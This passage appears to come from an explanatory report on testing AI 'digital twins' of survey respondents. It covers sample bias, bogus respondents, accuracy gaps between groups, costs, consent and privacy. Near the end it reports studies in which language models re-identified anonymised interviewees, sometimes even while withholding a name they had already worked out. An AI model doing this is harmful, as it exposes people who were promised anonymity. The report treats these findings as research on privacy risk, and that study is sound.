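The largest relative shortfall is among people without a high-school diploma, who made up only 24 of the 1,052 participants when the target implied about 112. The shortfall in the South is harder to interpret because the study did not record where participants lived at the time. The regional figures show where they lived at age 16, so someone who grew up in Ohio and moved to Texas counts as a Midwesterner.

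The imbalance in education probably made little difference to overall accuracy. Interview twins' accuracy differed by at most 4.0 percentage points between education groups, and about 15% of the sample would have to change groups to meet the targets. Reweighting could therefore change the overall accuracy of 69.4% by at most about 0.6 points (0.15 × 4.0).

Attributes without a quota are a bigger concern. Participants needed a microphone and about two free hours, preferably in one sitting. They had to be willing to tell an AI, aloud and in English, about arrests, debts, depression and drinking. The spoken English requirement excluded adults who speak only Spanish and probably many people who find speaking difficult. The sample also leaves out people who finished the first round but didn't return.

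The volunteers are probably more talkative, less private and more comfortable with AI than other Americans, although this is a guess based on the study's procedure. If it is right, the study may overstate how well interviews work for reserved people, who would give a twin less material. The likely shortage of people who distrust AI matters little for an assistant that people choose to use. But a hospital or employer that requires people to use an assistant also needs to know how it treats those who would rather avoid it.

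Toubia and his co-authors describe the Twin-2K-500 sample as representative, but all the participants had signed up with Prolific to take paid surveys. Matching the population on age, sex and ethnicity does not ensure a typical mix of education, income or politics, and Peng and colleagues found that the twins' accuracy varied with all of these.

### How Pew selects its panelists

Pew Research Center mails invitations to a random sample of homes from a Postal Service list that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. In each home, it selects the adult with the next birthday, so the household can't choose its most willing member. Panelists can answer in English or Spanish. Most answer online, but Pew also conducts live telephone interviews, which lets people without internet access take part. In a February 2026 survey, 189 of the 5,119 respondents answered by phone.

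Panelists usually respond once invited, but the cumulative response rate for that survey, which also counts people who refused to join the panel or later left it, was only 3%. The people who remain are unusually cooperative.

Pew corrects for some of this by weighting. If a group is half as common among respondents as in the population, each of its members counts about twice. Weighting also lets Pew survey extra members of a small group without distorting the national result. In February, it invited every non-Hispanic Asian panelist so that its figures for that group would be more precise, then weighted them down to their share of the population. Pew also limits the most extreme weights, because a few very large weights would make the results less precise.

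A tester could use the same weights to average twins' accuracy across panelists. But weighting, like a quota, corrects only for attributes that researchers measure, and it can't add people whom the survey excludes. Pew's surveys represent adults living outside institutions, so they leave out people in prisons and nursing homes.

### How accurate volunteer samples are

In the summer of 2021, Mercer and Lau gave the same questionnaire to almost 30,000 American adults. Half came from three probability panels, including Pew's own, and half from three commercial samples of volunteers. The researchers compared the answers with government figures on 28 subjects, such as employment, health and voting.

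The probability panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the volunteer samples by 5.8. All three volunteer samples had quotas for age, gender, race and education, and Mercer and Lau weighted all six samples in the same way, so the usual corrections did not eliminate the difference. On average, the volunteer samples overstated the share of adults receiving food stamps by 16 points and understated the share who had worked for pay in the previous week by 12. The volunteer samples' errors were about 11 points for Hispanic adults and for adults under 30, compared with 3.6 points in the probability panels.

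The probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 presidential election by 8 or 9 points, while two of the volunteer samples came within 1 point. People who agree to join such a panel seem more politically engaged than average, even after researchers weight the panels for voter registration and volunteering. A test on Pew's panelists may therefore overstate how well twins predict the political views of people who pay little attention to politics.

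### Respondents who don't answer truthfully

Mercer and Lau attribute much of the volunteer samples' error to "bogus respondents", who make little or no effort to answer truthfully and usually click "yes". In the volunteer samples, 8% of people said yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, compared with 1% to 2% in the probability panels.

Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, looked for bogus respondents in a November 2024 survey of 11,114 volunteers. The survey included four trap questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no. 10% of respondents claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used a social media platform that does not exist. 18% answered yes to at least one of the four questions.

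Such people can distort averages, as the food-stamp figures suggest, but they often do more harm to a test of individuals. Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question and 100 of them click at random. If 60% of the other 900 say yes, the survey will report about 59%, because the random answers nearly balance out. But a test of twins counts each of the 100 as a person whose answer the twin should have predicted, although that person's earlier answers contain no clue to it. If twins match 80% of the sincere answers and 50% of the random ones, their overall accuracy falls to 77%.

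Someone who always clicks "yes" causes the opposite error. After seeing a hundred yeses, a model will correctly predict another, which raises the twin's accuracy. Always clicking "yes" also raises test-retest agreement, so dividing accuracy by that agreement won't expose the problem. A pollster can sometimes detect false answers by comparing the total with government figures, but there are no such figures for what a particular person thinks.

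Bogus respondents can also distort comparisons between groups. Mercer found that the trap questions caught people who claimed to be Hispanic at a rate 22 points higher than white respondents, and also caught a high share of those who claimed to be under 30. Many of these claims were probably false. If a study found that twins predicted young Hispanic adults poorly, the result might partly reflect respondents who were neither young nor Hispanic.

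Removing these respondents is difficult. Excluding everyone who failed a trap question cut the share who said yes to at least 10 of 15 other questions from 7% to 1%. A commercial screening service cut it to 2%, but flagged nearly half of all respondents. Keeping only people whose details matched a voter register mostly removed real people and raised the share to 12%, because many sincere respondents had declined to give their name and address.

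Mercer considers randomly recruited panels generally immune to the problem. The risk in the twin studies is harder to judge because Mercer's figures come from a different sample of volunteers. A two-hour spoken interview is unlikely to attract people who want a quick reward, and researchers can read the transcript to check that the person was answering the questions. Surveys with only fixed answer options offer less protection.

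### Which groups the twins predict less well

Even if every participant is sincere, twins may work better for some groups than for others. Park and colleagues measured the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between the groups a method predicted best and worst. They also measured how much the groups differed in how consistently people repeated their own survey answers two weeks later.

| Participants grouped by | Demographic simulation | Interview twins | Interview and survey twins | People's own consistency |
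|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 7.9 | 6.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Education | 6.9 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Family income | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Race | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Gender | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

Detailed material reduced the accuracy gaps between ideological, educational and income groups. But the gap by race was larger for interview twins than for demographic simulations, and the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 points with demographics to 3.9 with interviews and surveys combined. A gap can grow even when accuracy improves for every group, if it improves more for some than for others.

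The comparison with people's own consistency is fairly reassuring, since inconsistency limits how accurately a twin can predict someone's answers. But the table doesn't show whether the groups that twins predicted worst were also the least consistent. If they weren't, people's inconsistency would not explain the twins' errors. The income comparison is also coarse, because it puts everyone with a family income of $25,000 or more in one group.

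These gaps are less certain when groups are small, because a few unusual people can move a group's average. For the combined twins, randomly shuffling participants among the education groups could produce a gap as large as the one observed. The study included only 24 people without a high-school diploma, too few to establish how well twins work for such people in general.

Among political groups, the older GPT-4o interview twins were least accurate for people who called themselves conservative, matching 62.6% of their answers, compared with 71.2% for those who called themselves extremely liberal. By education, they were least accurate for people without a high-school diploma, matching 62.0%, compared with 67.3% for people with graduate degrees. Peng and colleagues found the same education pattern in Twin-2K-500, but their twins were most accurate for political moderates. Which group twins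 predict worst may therefore depend on the model or the questions.

Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* also reports errors by party and race, but for whole-group percentages rather than individual answers. Across its three surveys, the average error was 16.1 points for Republicans and 13.6 for Democrats, including people who lean towards each party. By race, it was 12.5 points for white adults, 13.5 for Asian adults, 13.9 for Hispanic adults and 15.1 for Black adults.

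The differences by race are hard to interpret because the average error could be larger for a small group even if the twins were equally accurate for each person. Percentages from smaller groups have more sampling error, and individual twins' mistakes are less likely to cancel out. Group size is less likely to explain the party difference, because both parties have many supporters, but that difference almost disappeared in the March survey.

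The error for each party was larger than the 12.4-point average for the whole sample, partly because errors for the two parties can offset each other when combined. The twins often made a party's supporters look more uniform than they were. For example, 95% of Republicans' twins had a favourable view of Israel, compared with 58% of Republicans, and 86% of Democrats' twins considered billionaires bad for the country, compared with 45% of Democrats.

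### Public figures as a comparison

Public figures differ from the population far more than any of these samples do, and weighting can't fix this, because a set of senators contains nobody without a political career. But testers don't present public figures as a sample of the public. A test of how well a model predicts senators misses nobody if it covers every senator. It would be a mistake, though, to assume that the score also applies to ordinary users.

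Readers are more likely to make that mistake with volunteers, especially when researchers call the sample representative. Still, a flawed sample of ordinary people is a much better guide to ordinary users. It includes students, carers and people out of work, and researchers can recruit more people from any group it misses.

### Representative people, representative questions

Even a perfect sample of people would not make a score representative, because the score also depends on the questions. The General Social Survey tracks American society, so its questions are not a sample of what people ask an assistant. In the study by Park and colleagues, seven questions concerned whether abortion should be legal in various circumstances, and four concerned whether a person has the right to end their own life. Few people ask an assistant about either subject as often as they ask about work or shopping.

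Accuracy varied much more between questions than between groups of people. The GPT-4o interview twins were right for 98% of participants on whether they used the internet, but for only 15% on how rich or poor Black Americans tend to be. The internet question required no knowledge of the individual, since nearly everyone who joins an online study uses the internet, and the correlation between the twins' answers and the participants' was about zero. The question would have tested the twins' knowledge of individuals in a sample that included more people without internet access.

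Researchers can draw a random sample of Americans from a list of addresses, but there is no similar list of the questions an assistant will face. For one person, a tester could approximate that list with the person's past requests, used with permission, and sample from them at random. For a whole population, the tester would also have to decide whether each person or each request should count equally. If each request counts equally, a few heavy users could determine most of the score.

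## What does it cost to collect ground truth from ordinary people?

Researchers paid participants about $40 for each complete record in Twin-2K-500 and about $113 in the interview study, including what they spent on people who dropped out. The full cost is higher because these figures leave out recruitment fees and the researchers' time. Running a twin on a small model can cost as little as a cent per survey, but Pew shrank one of its tests because of the price of a leading model.

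### What participants received

Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys, or about $63,000 for the 1,052 people in the final sample. The second round cost another $30 each, for a total of about $95,000. By the recruitment firm's count, another 406 people finished the first round but never produced a complete record. Paying them for that round brings the total to about $119,000.

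The game bonuses probably added only a few dollars per round, because the researchers calculated them from the $5 dictator game.

Twin-2K-500 participants received $7 for each of the first three waves, $6 for the fourth, and a $10 bonus for completing all four (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025, *Database Report*).

| | Interview study | Twin-2K-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete records | 1,052 | 2,058 |
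| Payment for completing everything | $90 plus game bonuses | $37 |
| Time per person | About 3 hours 45 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| Total time for complete records | About 3,900 hours | About 5,000 hours |
| Total payments, including dropouts | About $119,000 | About $82,000 |
| Payments per complete record | $113 | $40 |

A test of individual alignment may need fewer people than the roughly 1,000 that Park and colleagues sampled to detect the effects in their five group experiments. When they compared interview twins with survey twins on second-round answers, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy was about 0.3 percentage points. With 200 people it would be about 0.6 points, still small enough to detect the gap of about nine points between interview twins and demographic simulations. Payments for 200 complete records would total about $23,000, but researchers could learn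 little about differences between groups from so small a sample.

Pew pays its panelists an average of $11 per survey, and they take fewer than two surveys a month, according to Pew Research Center's *Q&A* with its vice president of methods, Courtney Kennedy. Each twin in Pew's April test drew on at least two surveys, the one on political values and the one it had to predict. At the average rate, those answers cost about $22 per panelist, or $110,000 for 4,981 people. But Pew runs such surveys anyway, so it paid panelists nothing extra to build the twins. Kinzinger and Hartmann point out that other long-running panels also hold hundreds of answers per person, which researchers can use without collecting new data. However, the questions were chosen for other purposes.

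### What the payments leave out

Recruitment adds considerably to the cost. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) paid Prolific a $3.33 fee on top of each $10 payment. At that rate, the fees for Twin-2K-500 would have been about $27,000. Park and colleagues do not report what their recruitment firm charged, but the same rate would add about $40,000 to their bill. Pew's recruitment by mail costs even more. Kennedy gives no figure for it, but a new probability panel would cost more than the $11 per survey.

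Deng and colleagues put the price of a professional human interviewer at about $300 an hour, so 1,052 two-hour interviews would cost roughly $630,000. The commercial AI platform they used cost $20 for each half-hour interview. If the price rose in proportion to length, the 1,052 interviews would cost about $84,000. Park and colleagues built their own AI interviewer instead, so they paid no platform fee but had to design the software, test it in pilot interviews and pay for the speech and language models behind it.

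Scheduling human interviewers adds another expense. Deng and colleagues planned 30 interviews for about $5,000 but completed only 24, because many participants didn't show up and the interviewers still had to wait for them. Participants can talk to an AI interviewer whenever they like.

### What it costs to run the twins

With a small model, running twins costs far less than paying people. In *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations*, Venkat, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave 300 twins from Twin-2K-500 the 19 studies Peng and colleagues had used. Running the resulting 5,700 surveys on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini cost $60.49, or about 1.1 cents each. Paying people even a dollar per survey would have cost almost a hundred times as much.

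Most of that cent pays for sending the person's record. The 500 answers in a Twin-2K-500 record come to about 37,000 tokens, the words and word fragments by which providers charge. The software sent the record only once per survey, so a survey with two questions cost 1.06 cents per twin and one with 63 questions cost 1.38 cents.

Pew Research Center's method was much more expensive, because the software resent the profile and all earlier answers with each new question. If Venkat and colleagues had done this in their 63-question survey, they would have sent about 50 times as much text, though some providers charge less for repeated text. Pew cut its January test from 8,512 panelists to 6,700 because of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.6, and its budget also limited the number of questions and surveys.

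Asking everything at once can also cause errors. In one of the 19 studies, about 50 of the 300 twins misplaced an answer in a sequence of four questions. Such errors affected only 0.14% of all answers, and repairing them cost less than $2. Park and colleagues compromised by asking up to four questions at a time, which still required at least 45 requests per twin for the General Social Survey alone.

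Longer reasoning cost up to 3.8 times as much as the medium setting and did not make those twins more accurate. The researchers limited one check for leaked answers to 59 participants because of the cost. That check took 1.28 million requests to a small model, and the full sample would have needed about 23 million.

A developer has to pay again to run each new model, but can reuse the human answers if participants' consent allows it, as Park and colleagues did with their 2024 data.

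### How much material is worth buying?

Park and colleagues tested how much interview material their twins needed by randomly removing 80% of each transcript, leaving the equivalent of 24 minutes. Accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.1%, and the correlation for personality from 0.83 to 0.80. Simulations based on demographics scored 60.4%, so the twins kept about three quarters of the interview's accuracy advantage with a fifth of the material.

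The first-round payment was roughly $20 an hour, so cutting 96 minutes would save about $34,000 across the sample. The cut would also lower the twins' score from 50% to 39%, on a scale where 0% is always guessing the most common answer and 100% is matching people's own consistency. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on the purpose, but the loss is considerable for a test of how well a model predicts one person's answers.

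A real 24-minute interview might not do as well as the random fragments, which came from a conversation that covered every topic and gave participants time to relax and remember things. A short interview would have to skip or rush through topics. But its designers could keep only the most useful questions, so it might also do better than the experiment suggests.

Summaries reduce only the cost of running the model. Replacing the transcripts with bullet-point summaries lowered the interview twins' accuracy by only 0.7 points, but the researchers still needed the full two-hour conversations to produce the summaries. In the journal version of the Twin-2K-500 study, using a summary lowered accuracy from 71.7% to 70.1%. A developer who plans to run the same twins thousands of times may accept such a loss to send the model much less text.

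Using surveys instead of interviews would save more. Survey twins were about as accurate as interview twins, and the median participant spent 55 minutes on the first round's "survey components". The mean was 152 minutes, probably because some people left the page open. The 55 minutes seem to include the personality questionnaire and perhaps the games and experiments, so the General Social Survey alone probably took less time.

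The survey time also includes answering the scoring questions, which a tester has to collect anyway and can also use to build the twin. The interview took two more hours per person, worth about $42,000 across the sample at $20 an hour. Adding the interview to the survey answers raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, or by 3.1 points when the researchers scored the twins on second-round answers.

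More survey questions are not always worth paying for either. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes an analysis of Twin-2K-500 by Florès, in which twins scored 0.765 on accuracy with demographics alone and 0.757 with 500 of the person's answers. The paper cautions that this result applies only to accuracy, because the sample was too small to rule out a gain in correlation. Peng and colleagues did find such a gain in their larger test, so the extra questions may be worth more than the accuracy figures suggest.

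### When an interview still pays

If a tester knows that an assistant will help people arrange care for their parents, a few direct questions about care will probably be more useful than a life story. An interview makes more sense when the assistant's tasks aren't known yet. Park and colleagues recommend detailed interviews for simulations that will serve many purposes, and warn that an interview about fashion would not be worth its cost if the later questions were about exercise.

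The 2024 version of their study offers some evidence for this, since interview twins did clearly better than survey twins that had no closely related answers to draw on. But the comparison favours interviews, because the interview script touched on many of the subjects the researchers had removed from the survey twins' material.

The benefit of interviews may come from letting people talk rather than from follow-up questions. Deng and colleagues randomly assigned American homeowners to one of two half-hour interviews about windows and doors, either with an AI that asked follow-up questions or with a fixed list of questions that they answered aloud in a recording. Twins built from the interviews then predicted each person's reactions to real advertisements, mailings and marketing claims. Both kinds of twin predicted better than demographic personas, but the follow-up questions brought no further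 improvement. Giving the twins the person's response to one similar task did improve predictions of that person's ratings.

With 139 people in one group and 154 in the other, the study could have missed a small benefit, and reactions to window advertisements are a narrow test. Still, it suggests that a tester should spend money on relevant questions before paying for a more sophisticated interviewer. The follow-up questions did uncover more customer needs for the same budget. A tester could therefore interview a few dozen people to learn what they want from an assistant, then ask a larger sample about those things.

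### Public figures' records are not free

A test set on public figures needs no participants, but someone has to find each statement, establish its date and decide what position it expresses. The amount of work depends mainly on the form of the record. Researchers can download European Parliament roll-call votes with the member, date and choice already attached, so coding thousands of decisions takes almost no work.

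Speeches and interviews take much more work to code. Suppose a test set covers 100 politicians with 50 statements each, and each statement takes 15 minutes to code, including a second person's check. The coding would take 1,250 hours and, at $25 an hour, cost about $31,000, or more than $300 per politician. In this illustration, coding a public figure's statements could cost more than paying an ordinary person for an interview, surveys and a retest. Language models can do much of the sorting, but people still need to check whether a model has mistaken a joke or a quotation for the speaker's own view. Listening to the 11,000 hours of recordings behind *InterviewSim* would take one person more than five years of full-time work.

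A tester can also fill gaps in an ordinary person's record cheaply. If Tom's record contains nothing about nursing homes, the tester can ask him, and five minutes of his time costs little more than a dollar at the rate Twin-2K-500 paid. With a senator who has never discussed the subject, the tester has to leave the question out.

### Keeping the answers up to date

Testers can still use old answers to check whether a model can predict what someone said in 2024. Those answers are less useful for checking whether an assistant suits that person now, so a tester who wants current ground truth has to keep paying to collect it.

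Repeating the interview study's surveys every year with a panel of 1,000 people would cost about $47,000 a year before fees, if 28% dropped out each time, as they did between that study's two rounds. Paying the 720 who stay $30 each would cost $21,600, and replacing the other 280, with a new interview and a retest for each, would cost $25,200. Dropout over a year could well be higher, since Park and colleagues waited only about two weeks between rounds. Twin-2K-500 kept 82% of its participants through all four waves, perhaps partly because it paid a $10 bonus for finishing.

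Testers can save money by repeating only the questions whose answers are likely to change. A participant's opinion of the president may change within a year, so it's worth asking about again, but their account of their childhood will stay much the same. Paying 1,000 people about $15 an hour to answer questions for ten minutes would cost about $2,500 before fees. Testers also need to repeat some questions within a few weeks, to separate real changes of mind from ordinary inconsistency.

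There is little evidence that twins can replace people's answers, though asking them would be cheaper. Wang and colleagues reconstructed 12 behavioural studies with Twin-2K-500 and tested whether the twins' predictions could reduce the number of human answers needed for a reliable result. They added a study of how Democrats and Republicans think the other side sees them, where knowing someone's party should have helped. Neither newer models nor more information about each person reliably reduced the number of answers needed. Those tests concerned group results, where individual errors can cancel out, so a tester who needs one person's current views has even less reason to ask the twin instead of paying the person.

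## What have participants agreed to, and what may be shared?

Participants in the interview study agreed that researchers could build models of them, but only for academic research. Members of older survey panels agreed to research in more general terms, often years before anyone built digital twins. As a result, companies can't use some of the best records for testing their assistants.

### What participants agreed to

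Park and colleagues spent more than six months working out the consent procedure with Stanford's ethics board. They told participants that the models would simulate how they might behave or answer survey questions, and that other academics might get access to the models and the data. They warned that replacing names with pseudonyms would not guarantee anonymity, and that future models might infer more from an interview than current ones can. Participants can withdraw at any time, and the team has promised to do its best to honour removal requests for 25 years after the study ends.

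The team has released less than the consent allows. Researchers can apply to use participants' de-identified survey answers, the twins' answers and each person's scores for academic work. The team has not released the interviews or the twins built from them. An approved researcher could therefore check the published accuracy or calculate a new measure, but couldn't build interview twins with a different model.

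The limit to academic use matters because three of the researchers co-founded Simile, which develops simulations of people. Park and colleagues state that nobody has used the interviews or the twins built from them commercially and that nobody will. Stanford holds all the data. The assurance doesn't extend to the method, and the team has published the code for its AI interviewer. Participants therefore have a clear promise that no company will sell simulations of them built from this study, but their interviews may still have helped companies learn how to simulate people, which some participants may object to.

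Twin-2K-500 is at the other extreme. Anyone can download the participants' answers, without their names, and the licence lets them use the data for any purpose, including commercially, as long as they credit the source.

Pew's terms are older and more general. Pew Research Center's *Privacy Statement for American Trends Panel Members* (2024) allows the Center to use members' information for non-profit research and to publish their answers in de-identified form. It mentions statistical profiles of the panel and "aggregated statistical modeling", but not models of individual members. The Center's *Terms and Conditions for participation in the American Trends Panel*, which people accept when they join, don't mention such models either. The twins that Pew built in 2026 can reasonably count as research, but a panelist who had read both documents probably wouldn't have expected Pew to build a twin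 of them.

Pew also has rules for its own staff. Deane (2026) writes in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that the Center does not use AI to create synthetic public opinion and never puts respondents' identifying information into open, public AI tools. The twin experiment fits the first rule if it counts as a test of synthetic polling rather than a use of it. It is harder to settle whether a profile is identifying. The privacy statement treats demographic information as personal only when identifying information accompanies it, but a long profile can sometimes identify someone without a name.

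According to the LISS panel's *Ethics* page, people who join the Dutch panel tick a box after their first questionnaire to consent to scientific and policy-relevant research. The panel does no commercial research. Researchers can download the answers free of charge after signing a statement that they won't release information about individuals, according to the panel's *access data* page. Researchers can't pass the data on to others.

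It is unclear how that last rule applies to language models. Jia and colleagues built their personas from LISS answers with models from OpenAI and Google, which normally run on the provider's computers. Whether using these models counts as passing data on depends on the provider's contract and on what the archive permits. By contrast, the licence of the German Socio-Economic Panel explicitly bars researchers from sending its data to commercial models.

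American archives have started to write explicit rules on using AI with their data. ICPSR (2024), a large archive of social science data, allows language models only if they meet conditions on how they retain users' data or run within a secure network. Since March 2026, anyone who downloads public files from MIDUS, a long-running study of ageing, has had to agree not to upload them to public platforms such as ChatGPT or Claude, according to ICPSR's *Using AI with MIDUS, NSHAP, Add Health and Other NACDA-hosted Data*. These rules bind researchers, and we can't infer from them whether participants would accept a model of themselves.

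| Project | Uses allowed | What outsiders can get | Models of individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview study | Academic research | De-identified survey answers and twins' answers, on application | Participants agreed to them |
| Twin-2K-500 | Any use, with credit | All answers, without names | The main purpose of the dataset |
| Pew's panel | Non-profit research by Pew | De-identified survey answers | Not mentioned in the members' terms |
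| LISS panel | Scientific and policy research | Survey answers, after signing a statement | Allowed only if they count as such research |

### What a twin adds to a table of answers

Pew lets its panelists skip sensitive questions, such as those about religion or health. If Tom skips a question about depression, his twin will still answer it, despite his choice not to. The answer may be wrong, but a false claim that he is depressed could hurt him as much as a true one if someone connects it with him.

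Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, that AI may generate information about participants that they did not provide. People may therefore still count as research subjects, with the protections that brings, even when a researcher only reuses an old dataset that seemed anonymous.

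People who agree to have a twin made also agree to let it be asked questions that nobody has written yet. Park and colleagues told participants about this possibility in general terms. Daniel might be happy for researchers to ask his twin about taxes and nursing homes but not about his marriage. A consent form could let him rule out subjects, and the researchers could then refuse requests to ask about them. However, the researchers can't enforce his choice once someone else has his transcript.

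A twin also allows experiments that would be impractical with the person. A campaign could try hundreds of messages on Daniel's twin to find the one most likely to change his vote. This might not work well at present, because twins capture little of what distinguishes one person from another. The campaign would also need to know who Daniel was to send him the message. As models improve, twins could become more accurate and Daniel could become easier to identify.

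### What withdrawal can undo

Deleting a prompted twin is simple in principle. Prompting does not change the language model, so once the researchers delete the person's transcript and survey answers, they can no longer run the twin. The twin's earlier answers remain in the results unless the researchers remove those too.

Withdrawal is harder to honor once a model has been trained on a participant's data. Park and colleagues trained Qwen on many participants' interviews and answers, and each person's data slightly changed the model. If one participant withdraws, deleting her files does not undo that change. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without her data, which becomes expensive if people withdraw one at a time.

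The biggest problem with honouring withdrawals is that other people may already have copies of the data. Stanford can delete an interview that it has never released, and it can ask approved researchers to delete survey answers. Nobody can recall every copy of a public dataset, and under the Twin-2K-500 licence the publisher can't take back permission from people who already have the data. Pew's panelists can leave whenever they like, but their de-identified answers may already be in published files. Researchers can therefore honour withdrawals more fully when they have shared less.

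### Does simulation undercut participation?

Some critics object even to twins that people have agreed to. In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, Agnew and colleagues (2024) reviewed proposals to replace human participants with language models. They found that the proposals were often meant to save money or make data more diverse, and argued that replacing people conflicts with the reasons for involving them, namely representation, inclusion and understanding.

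When Tom takes part in research, he can do more than answer questions. He can say that a question makes no sense, refuse to answer it, or tell the researchers that they have missed what matters to him. If a company asks his twin to choose between two assistants, Tom can do none of this and may never learn that his data was used. The company could still claim that it had consulted people like him.

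Supporters of simulation can reply that the realistic alternative is often to ask nobody, since a small developer may be unable to afford a survey for every product change. A simulated user can also read distressing material without being harmed. The argument that twins let researchers include people who rarely have time for surveys is weak, because a twin requires a lot of data from the person, and twins are worst at predicting uncommon views.

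The objection is strongest when a twin replaces the person as judge, and much weaker when a tester scores a model against Tom's own answers, because the tester then needs Tom's participation and treats him as the authority on his views. Rothschild and colleagues consider synthetic respondents especially risky outside clearly labelled pilot work and exploration.

### Why long interviews are hard to anonymise

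People can be recognised from a combination of facts even after their names are removed. Many people are dentists, but few of them grew up in New Hampshire and have three children and a brother in prison. A life story contains dozens of such details. The interview in Park and colleagues' study also asked for a date of birth and covered the participant's neighbourhood. According to an older estimate, date of birth, gender and ZIP code single out about 87% of Americans.

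Language models can use such details to identify participants. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which professionals told an AI interviewer how they used AI, after removing some identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) examined the 125 interviews with scientists. In 24 of these, the scientists mentioned published work, and widely available models linked six of the 24 to specific publications. Some were single-author theses, which identified the interviewee. Li checked the matches by hand and found that the interviews and publications shared many specific details.

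Besides discussing their research, some interviewees doubted their own technical skills, criticised colleagues, or described uses of AI that their institutions might not allow. Li also found that the AI interviewer's follow-up questions had sometimes drawn out the details that together identified a project. Park and colleagues' interviewer also asked many follow-up questions, which probably made the participants easier to recognise.

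In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) later extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. Because nobody outside Anthropic knows who the interviewees were, Wen and Li couldn't count how many people the models missed. They therefore wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had described themselves publicly online. The best models named the right person in 47% to 48% of these.

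That figure almost certainly overstates the risk for a typical participant in a twin study, because the people it is based on had an unusual amount of information about themselves online. However, the interviewees' side of each artificial conversation was only about 800 words long, while participants in the interview study spoke about 6,500. Friends, relatives and employers may also recognise a participant from a life story that no search engine could link to them.

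The usual protections help only partly. Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews that models had been able to identify, but at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews. Replacing true details with plausible false ones halved the models' average accuracy. When Wen and Li instructed models to protect privacy, accuracy fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, but in 37% of the responses that withheld the name, the model had already identified it.

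False details would also damage the twin. If a researcher changes Tom's job, home town and father's illness, the model will predict someone else's answers. Summaries can still identify people because they keep the identifying facts. Answers to fixed survey questions are safer, since few people publish their answers about sunk costs or patience. But an acquaintance who knew that someone had taken part might still find her record from her age, region, religion and income.

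Anthropic told Li that participants had consented to the public release of their raw transcripts and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. Anthropic regarded removing identifying details as a courtesy, not a privacy safeguard. Li objected that the AI interviewer had assured some participants that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. Consent checkboxes are a poor defence against re-identification, because a participant in the middle of a conversation can't easily tell which details that seem harmless will identify her when combined.

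### Public figures who never agreed

Researchers rarely ask politicians for permission to test a model on their votes. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data about people's political opinions, including those of politicians, unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent, which LISS obtains from its members. Others cover data that the person has "manifestly made public" and research carried out under legal safeguards.

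A member of the European Parliament who gives a speech or votes by roll call has probably made that position public. A leaked message or a colleague's account of a private conversation would not qualify for the exception. The exception also doesn't cover all other data on the same subject. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a man who had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event had not thereby allowed Meta to use other data about it for personalised advertising. The court had ruled in 2022 that the special protection extends to data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly. A twin that inferred a politician's private religious doubts from her votes might therefore need a separate justification. Even when an exception applies, researchers still need a general legal basis for using the data.

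American rules are looser. Federal regulations define a human subject as someone a researcher interacts with to obtain data, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains. A two-hour interview meets the first condition. A study of senators' recorded votes meets neither, so it usually requires no consent. These regulations apply mainly to research that the federal government conducts or funds, so a company that pays for its own tests may fall outside them.

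Some countries restrict the use of particular public records. In 2019, France made it a crime to use judges' names to analyse or predict how they decide cases. Zambrano's study of French rulings used pseudonyms for the judges.

It can be legal to build a twin from someone's public record even if that person would object. The objection is weakest when the model predicts a politician's vote, since voters are entitled to examine how their representatives behave, and stronger when it answers for her on subjects she has kept private. Researchers can also ask the person to cooperate, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett did in the test of a model trained on his work.

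### Open data and spoiled tests

Publishing the data lets other researchers find mistakes. Ahn and colleagues needed the individual answers to show that item means predicted people's answers better than the Twin-2K-500 twins did. Other teams have used the same dataset to try new models, shorter profiles and new scoring methods. In the interview study, approved researchers can try new scoring methods on the released answers, but they can't rebuild the interview twins with new models or shorter profiles.

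The public files of Twin-2K-500 include the held-out answers along with the rest of each person's record. Developers who train models on large amounts of internet text may include these files, deliberately or not. A model could then recall part of a participant's record instead of inferring it, as models already may with public figures. Removing the participant's name wouldn't prevent this, because the hundreds of answers in the prompt could act as a cue. There is no direct evidence that this has happened, but a rising score on a public test will be harder to interpret with each new model.

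Even when researchers keep the data private, running a twin on a commercial model normally means sending the person's record to the provider. The provider's terms determine how long it keeps the record and whether it can train on it. Rothschild and colleagues advise telling participants about outside platforms that may keep or learn from their data, and warn that consumer versions of AI tools need particular care. Researchers can avoid sending the data by running an open-weight model on their own computers. In the interview study, doing this without extra training would have lowered accuracy by about four percentage points.

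### Ways to share without giving everything away

With controlled access, researchers apply for the data and accept limits on how they use it. LISS Data Archive (2025) lets anyone read descriptions of its data but grants access to the answers only under agreed terms. Other researchers can then check a study's results, and the answers stay off the open internet. But this depends on users keeping their promises, and an archive may not notice when someone uploads a file to a chatbot.

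A scoring server would protect the held-out answers better. The organisation that collected the data would publish the questions and some material about each person but keep the answers used for scoring. Testers would submit their predictions and receive a score. If the material about each person were also too sensitive to publish, testers could submit their model, and the organisation would run it on its own computers. Companies may be unwilling to hand over their best models, so the organisation might instead need a contract under which the company runs the test and keeps none of the data.

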